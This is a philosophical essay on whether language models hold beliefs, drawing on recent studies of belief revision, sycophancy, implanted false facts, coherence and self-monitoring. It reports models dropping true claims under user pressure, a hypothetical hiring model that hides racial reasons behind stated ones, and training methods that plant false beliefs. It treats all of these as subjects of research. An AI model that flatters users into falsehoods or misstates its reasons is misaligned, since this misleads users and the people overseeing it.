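The four conditions set a workable standard for belief-like representation, one that requires more than carrying information about truth. But they don't include the strict philosophical requirements.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given the model's evidence, but chose accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain success. If engineers trained a model only on books that put Paris in Spain, the model could reasonably represent Paris as being in Spain, but the representation would be inaccurate. They accept that reasonableness might be the better condition for models with such unusual training.

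They also leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, whether during training or within a conversation. A model could therefore meet all four conditions even if no evidence in a conversation could change how it represented some fact. Helton would deny that such a representation is a belief, just as she denies that Sheryl's conviction about the market is one. Coherence doesn't require a model to respond to evidence, because it concerns whether the model's representations fit together at one time. It also doesn't guarantee inferential integration, since two representations can be consistent without the model ever drawing a conclusion from them.

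Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately limit their conditions to how beliefs track truth and guide action. None of them requires consciousness, so a representation could meet them even if the model had no conscious experience of it. The representation could also affect what the model writes without the model being able to report it.

The conditions don't require endorsement either. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews people for jobs and explains its recommendations. It might reject an applicant because of race but give different reasons. The representation behind the decision could be accurate, coherent, uniform and in constant use, even if the model didn't cite it when asked why it rejected the applicant.

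## Whether language models respond to reasons or consciously endorse anything

Suppose a user tells a language model that the library now closes at eight, and pastes in the new notice. The model accepts the correction and uses the new time for the rest of the conversation. An hour later, someone else asks the same model when the library closes and gets the old time. Whether the model changed its mind depends on what "the model" refers to, and there are at least three candidates for the believer:

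- **The trained network.** The correction need not have altered its weights.
- **The character it presents**, such as a polite assistant with a name. One network can present many characters, including one who thinks the earth is flat, and the same character can turn up in many conversations.
- **A single conversation**, meaning the network together with the text so far. The conversation took up the correction, and its view about the library ended when it did.

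Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared how much a model's answers depend on the network and on the individual conversation. They had two models reason about cases such as whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf. For each case they collected five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so two conversations that start from the same facts can reach different views. But answers in one conversation still helped to predict answers in another, as one would expect if much of what a model says comes from the weights its conversations share.

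One candidate for having beliefs may therefore meet a condition on belief that another doesn't. A conversation can change within seconds in response to the library's notice, while the network changes in response only if engineers train it further.

### Predicting answers from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder tested whether attributing beliefs to models predicts what they do, as interpretationists require. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case, saying how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other 13.

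If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. The researchers assumed that *z* affects each yes-or-no decision like this:

ln(chance of yes ÷ chance of no) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z* ÷ (1 − *z*))

Here *a* and *b* can differ from prompt to prompt, but *b* must be positive, so a model that believes more strongly that a patient is ill must be more likely to order the test. The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

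For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable and more easily swayed by wording. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the chance of illness is above one in three, so an instruction to act above that threshold should produce the same decisions. Weaker models were often more reluctant to act when the choice was a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

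These results weaken the worry that models' answers are too unstable to express beliefs, at least for capable models and one-off decisions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. The experiments also did little to test belief revision. The estimated beliefs depended on the evidence, since different medical records led to different values of *z*, but the researchers did not give a model new evidence about a patient it had already assessed.

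### Giving in and changing one's mind

A belief that responds to reasons should change when someone supplies good evidence against it, but not when someone merely insists that it is false. Another person's word is some evidence, since people are often right. But repeating a claim more firmly adds little, just as the chimpanzees learned little about where the food was from a second shake of the same box. Someone who gives in to insistence alone would drop a true belief as readily as a false one.

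Language models often give in to pressure from users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that models at first firmly accepted: that the earth is round, that evolution is true, that the moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each 20-turn conversation, the user tried a different tactic every turn but never offered evidence against the claim itself. Some tactics appealed to friendship, and others to the model's inability to check its sources. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in at a turn if, in any run, it endorsed the user's false claim or openly suspended judgement.

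All eight models from October 2025 gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Their eight successors from February 2026, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship better, but the researchers still got each of them to change its position. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims did not work as *core beliefs*, which people keep even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so much else depends on them. The test was strict, since a model failed if it gave in during just one of five runs, and people were not given the same 20-turn test for comparison.

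The tactics also differ in whether the model is responding to reasons. A model that calls the earth flat to prove its friendship is not responding to a reason for thinking it is flat, whereas one that suspends judgement because it can't verify its sources is at least responding to an argument. Helton counts undercutting evidence as a reason to revise a belief. But the argument is a poor one for doubting the shape of the earth in particular, and the model's mistake is to give it far too much weight.

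A better test of whether a model responds to reasons uses the same question and the same pressure to change its answer in two sets of conversations, and adds evidence in only one set. If the model changes its answer equally often in both sets, it is responding to the pressure. Adding an irrelevant note to a third set would show whether any extra text has the same effect as evidence.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, ran a similar test on four small models. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model answered incorrectly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer, sometimes worded as the user's own opinion.

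| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B was best at distinguishing pressure from evidence, while the two Llama models changed their answers in response to both. The comparison is rough, because the first column covers questions a model got right and the others cover questions it got wrong. A model could also have corrected some answers by copying the right ones from the note.

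Larger models show a similar mixture. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a certain wrong answer was right. The models adopted this answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often still as the source's stated accuracy improved. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference to how much the user's claim influenced it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models are sycophantic mainly because they give the user's word too much weight as evidence, not because they seek approval.

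Their figures also show why resisting the user is not enough. When half of the claims were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, so it missed many corrections it should have accepted.

Not all models are sensitive to sources in this way. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that models which handle both images and text were swayed more by a bare statement of the wrong answer than by appeals to authority or majority opinion. A model's confidence may also move in the right direction for the wrong reason. *BASIL* (2025), which measures sycophancy against Bayes' rule, found that social pressure often brought overcautious models closer to the rational answer by accident. For example, if the evidence warrants 80% confidence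 but a model reaches only 60%, the user's enthusiasm might push it to 70%.

In these models, one process seems to respond to both evidence and insistence without distinguishing them well. When Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Training can have the same effect. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on fact-checking questions. It then yielded 33 percentage points less, but its use of evidence fell by about 50 points. One could apply Flores's account of masking and say that the models have a capacity to follow evidence and that sycophancy interferes with it, but these results fit that account poorly. If sycophancy only masked the capacity, removing it should have left the capacity intact.

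### Facts implanted by training

Training can change the network's output in every conversation. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tens of thousands of documents as if a false claim were true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained another model on these documents and tested how deeply the training had implanted the claim.

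A model trained on the cake documents used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Models generally kept implanted claims after a warning that they had learned something false, and after four turns of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Telling a model to think for longer made little difference. Models held claims that contradict basic science less firmly. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Claims that appeared only in the prompt also affected what models did, but models often abandoned them when challenged.

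Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, whereas Helton would deny that a state is a belief if no evidence could change it. Both can be right, since a reader who had seen 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F might reasonably refuse to change her mind after a short argument. Engineers could presumably get the model to drop the claim by training it on accurate documents, but it is less clear that this would be rational revision. Such training does change the network in a way that depends on what the documents say, unlike the blow that wipes out a belief in Helton's example. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that training favours claims that appear often or in sources that look trustworthy. Favouring claims because their sources look trustworthy is more like weighing evidence than favouring them because they are repeated.

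Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained a small model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new false claims without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before. But a doubtful user could talk the model out of these claims more easily than out of claims trained into the weights.

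### Which models coherence norms apply to

A person who believes that Paris is in France and also that it is not is irrational. A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call the toaster *arational* and argue that some language models are like it in this respect:

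1. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there need be nothing wrong with a false imagining.
2. A model trained only to predict text has states whose job is to help it predict that text. A false but simple picture of the world could do this job well, so the states are not defective just because they are false.
3. Such a model therefore has no beliefs, and since the text it learns from contradicts itself, nothing requires the model to be coherent.
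4. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give some of its states the job of being true. They can then be beliefs.
5. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so norms of coherence apply to a model trained in this way.

Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or training text chosen for its accuracy, might also give a model's states this job. To apply norms about degrees of belief, they compare how likely the model is to assent to a question with how likely it is to dissent:

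degree of belief = chance of assent ÷ (chance of assent + chance of dissent)

Suppose a model is asked whether Paris is in France. It has a 60% chance of answering "yes" or the equivalent, a 20% chance of answering "no", and a 20% chance of avoiding the question. On this measure, which leaves out the chance of avoidance, its degree of belief that Paris is in France is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. The measure would not work for a model that lies.

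The fourth step is the most doubtful. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and Ma and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy partly to this kind of training. The same process that gives a model's states the function of being true may therefore also give them the function of pleasing people. It also matters whether the norms apply to the whole network or to each conversation separately. If one conversation concludes that a patient is ill and another that she is not, the network may be incoherent, but two separate believers would merely disagree.

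### Self-monitoring and a workspace

Some theories hold that consciousness depends on a mind monitoring its own states. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of consciousness based on these theories. A system shows this sign if its beliefs guide its actions and it tends to update those beliefs by monitoring itself.

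Researchers gave Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They treated the representations of Paris and New York in the models' activations as rival beliefs and measured which was stronger. False claims attributed to an encyclopedia strengthened the wrong answer more than claims attributed to an anonymous Reddit post. When the researchers boosted the answer that the model had not chosen, the balance shifted toward that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

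To test self-monitoring, the researchers showed each model 30 questions, each with a number from 1 to 3 indicating how strongly the model had represented a certain answer. Without explaining what the numbers meant, they then asked the model to supply them for new questions. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%, but on puzzles about pronouns Llama hardly beat chance. When the researchers strengthened the wrong answer inside Gemma without changing the question, Gemma reported a high number for that answer on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%.

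Gemma's reports therefore depended partly on its internal states, not just on the wording of the questions, which is evidence of a limited kind of access. But the experiment did not show that either model uses such monitoring to correct its beliefs, as the sign of consciousness requires. The experiment also used "belief" in a weaker sense than usual, because a neutral sentence that only mentioned the rival answer shifted the measure too, though much less than a claim that the answer was correct. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say that their results do not prove consciousness.

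Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a more general kind of access. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, was inspired by the theory that a small part of what the brain processes enters a "global workspace", where it becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic.

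To look for something similar in a language model, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a method that measures how an activation affects what the model goes on to say, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The model could report these concepts, call them up and hold them on request, and use them in unspoken steps of reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active, Claude can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked these representations, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more advanced abilities.

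The division resembles the one Stich drew between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Concepts in the workspace can be reported and combined with many others, while correct grammar does not depend on them. But a model can have the concept "France" available without believing anything about France. Sutradhar and Roger studied something closer to belief. They used the same lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" while a model answered. These words appeared when the original model dealt with a false claim, but much less in the model they had trained to accept the claims in its prompt. This suggests that the trained model was not privately rejecting the claims, although a model can fail to mark a claim as false without taking it to be true.

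None of this establishes phenomenal consciousness. Someone who thinks that being conscious is just being globally available could count the workspace as evidence that Claude is conscious. But a critic can reply that the doctor's unconscious duplicate would also have a workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Standing by an answer

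A model's assertion may not be endorsement either. A model can give reasons when asked, which is part of being answerable in Hieronymi's sense, but Sutradhar and Roger note that the reasoning it states may not be what produced its answer. The reasons people give sometimes also differ from what influenced them, as happened with the men Hess showed the retouched photograph.

A more serious difficulty is telling endorsement from pretence. In one of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, the user asked a DeepSeek model to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, and it replied that the earth is flat. This reads like a line in a play, and the researchers accept that they could not rule out unannounced pretence. If the character was only playing along then, it may also have been playing along when it said that the earth is round.

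The two statements might differ in how long the speaker stays committed to them. Within one conversation, a character that keeps to a claim under pressure, gives reasons for it and withdraws it when the evidence changes does much of what answerability requires. But its commitment may end with the conversation. A user who returned the next day and asked why it had made the claim would be talking to the same network, and perhaps the same character, but possibly not to anything that had made up its mind about the question.

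### Belief with an asterisk

Eric Schwitzgebel offers a way to talk about such systems without first deciding whether they are conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, proposes the term *belief\** for belief stripped of any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model believes\* something if it:

- consistently says so when asked;
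- often says things that fit with it when it is relevant;
- rarely denies it or claims not to know;
- commonly draws obvious conclusions from it when they matter;
- keeps these tendencies fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against it.

The last condition requires some responsiveness to evidence, so a model that changes its answer just because someone insists fails it. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that models of that time lacked beliefs\* about many such matters but might have them about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The models that Smolin and Wilder found most predictable are much newer and probably do better, though a full test would also have to include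 the kind of pressure Sokol and colleagues applied.

Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk eventually. Suppose a robot nurse goes to the drawer where it left some pills yesterday, finds it empty and asks whether somebody has moved them. It would be natural to say the robot thought the pills were there, whatever we believe about its inner life.

Smithies would object to dropping the asterisk, because on his view it could not be unreasonable for a robot without experiences to keep looking in the empty drawer. Overgaard and Salice would also deny that the robot believes anything. Functionalists about thought, such as Block, and interpretationists, such as Dennett, do not need the asterisk. For functionalists, the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer if its states do what beliefs do. For interpretationists, it believes this if attributing beliefs to it makes good sense of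 its behaviour.

Schwitzgebel's case for ignoring a believer's inner workings seems to help those who would say without qualification that a machine has beliefs. He imagines two friends who act, think and feel alike but have very different workings inside. People would want a single word for what the friends have in common, and he thinks that word is "belief". By the same reasoning, people would also want a word for what a robot nurse and a human nurse have in common when both go to the same drawer for the pills. Schwitzgebel can reply that people care about what a believer feels as well as what she does. This is convincing for a friend's low opinion of one's new boyfriend, which matters partly because of what she silently thinks and feels. It is less convincing for a belief about where the pills are, since a patient who asks whether the nurse knows mainly wants to find out whether the pills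 will arrive.
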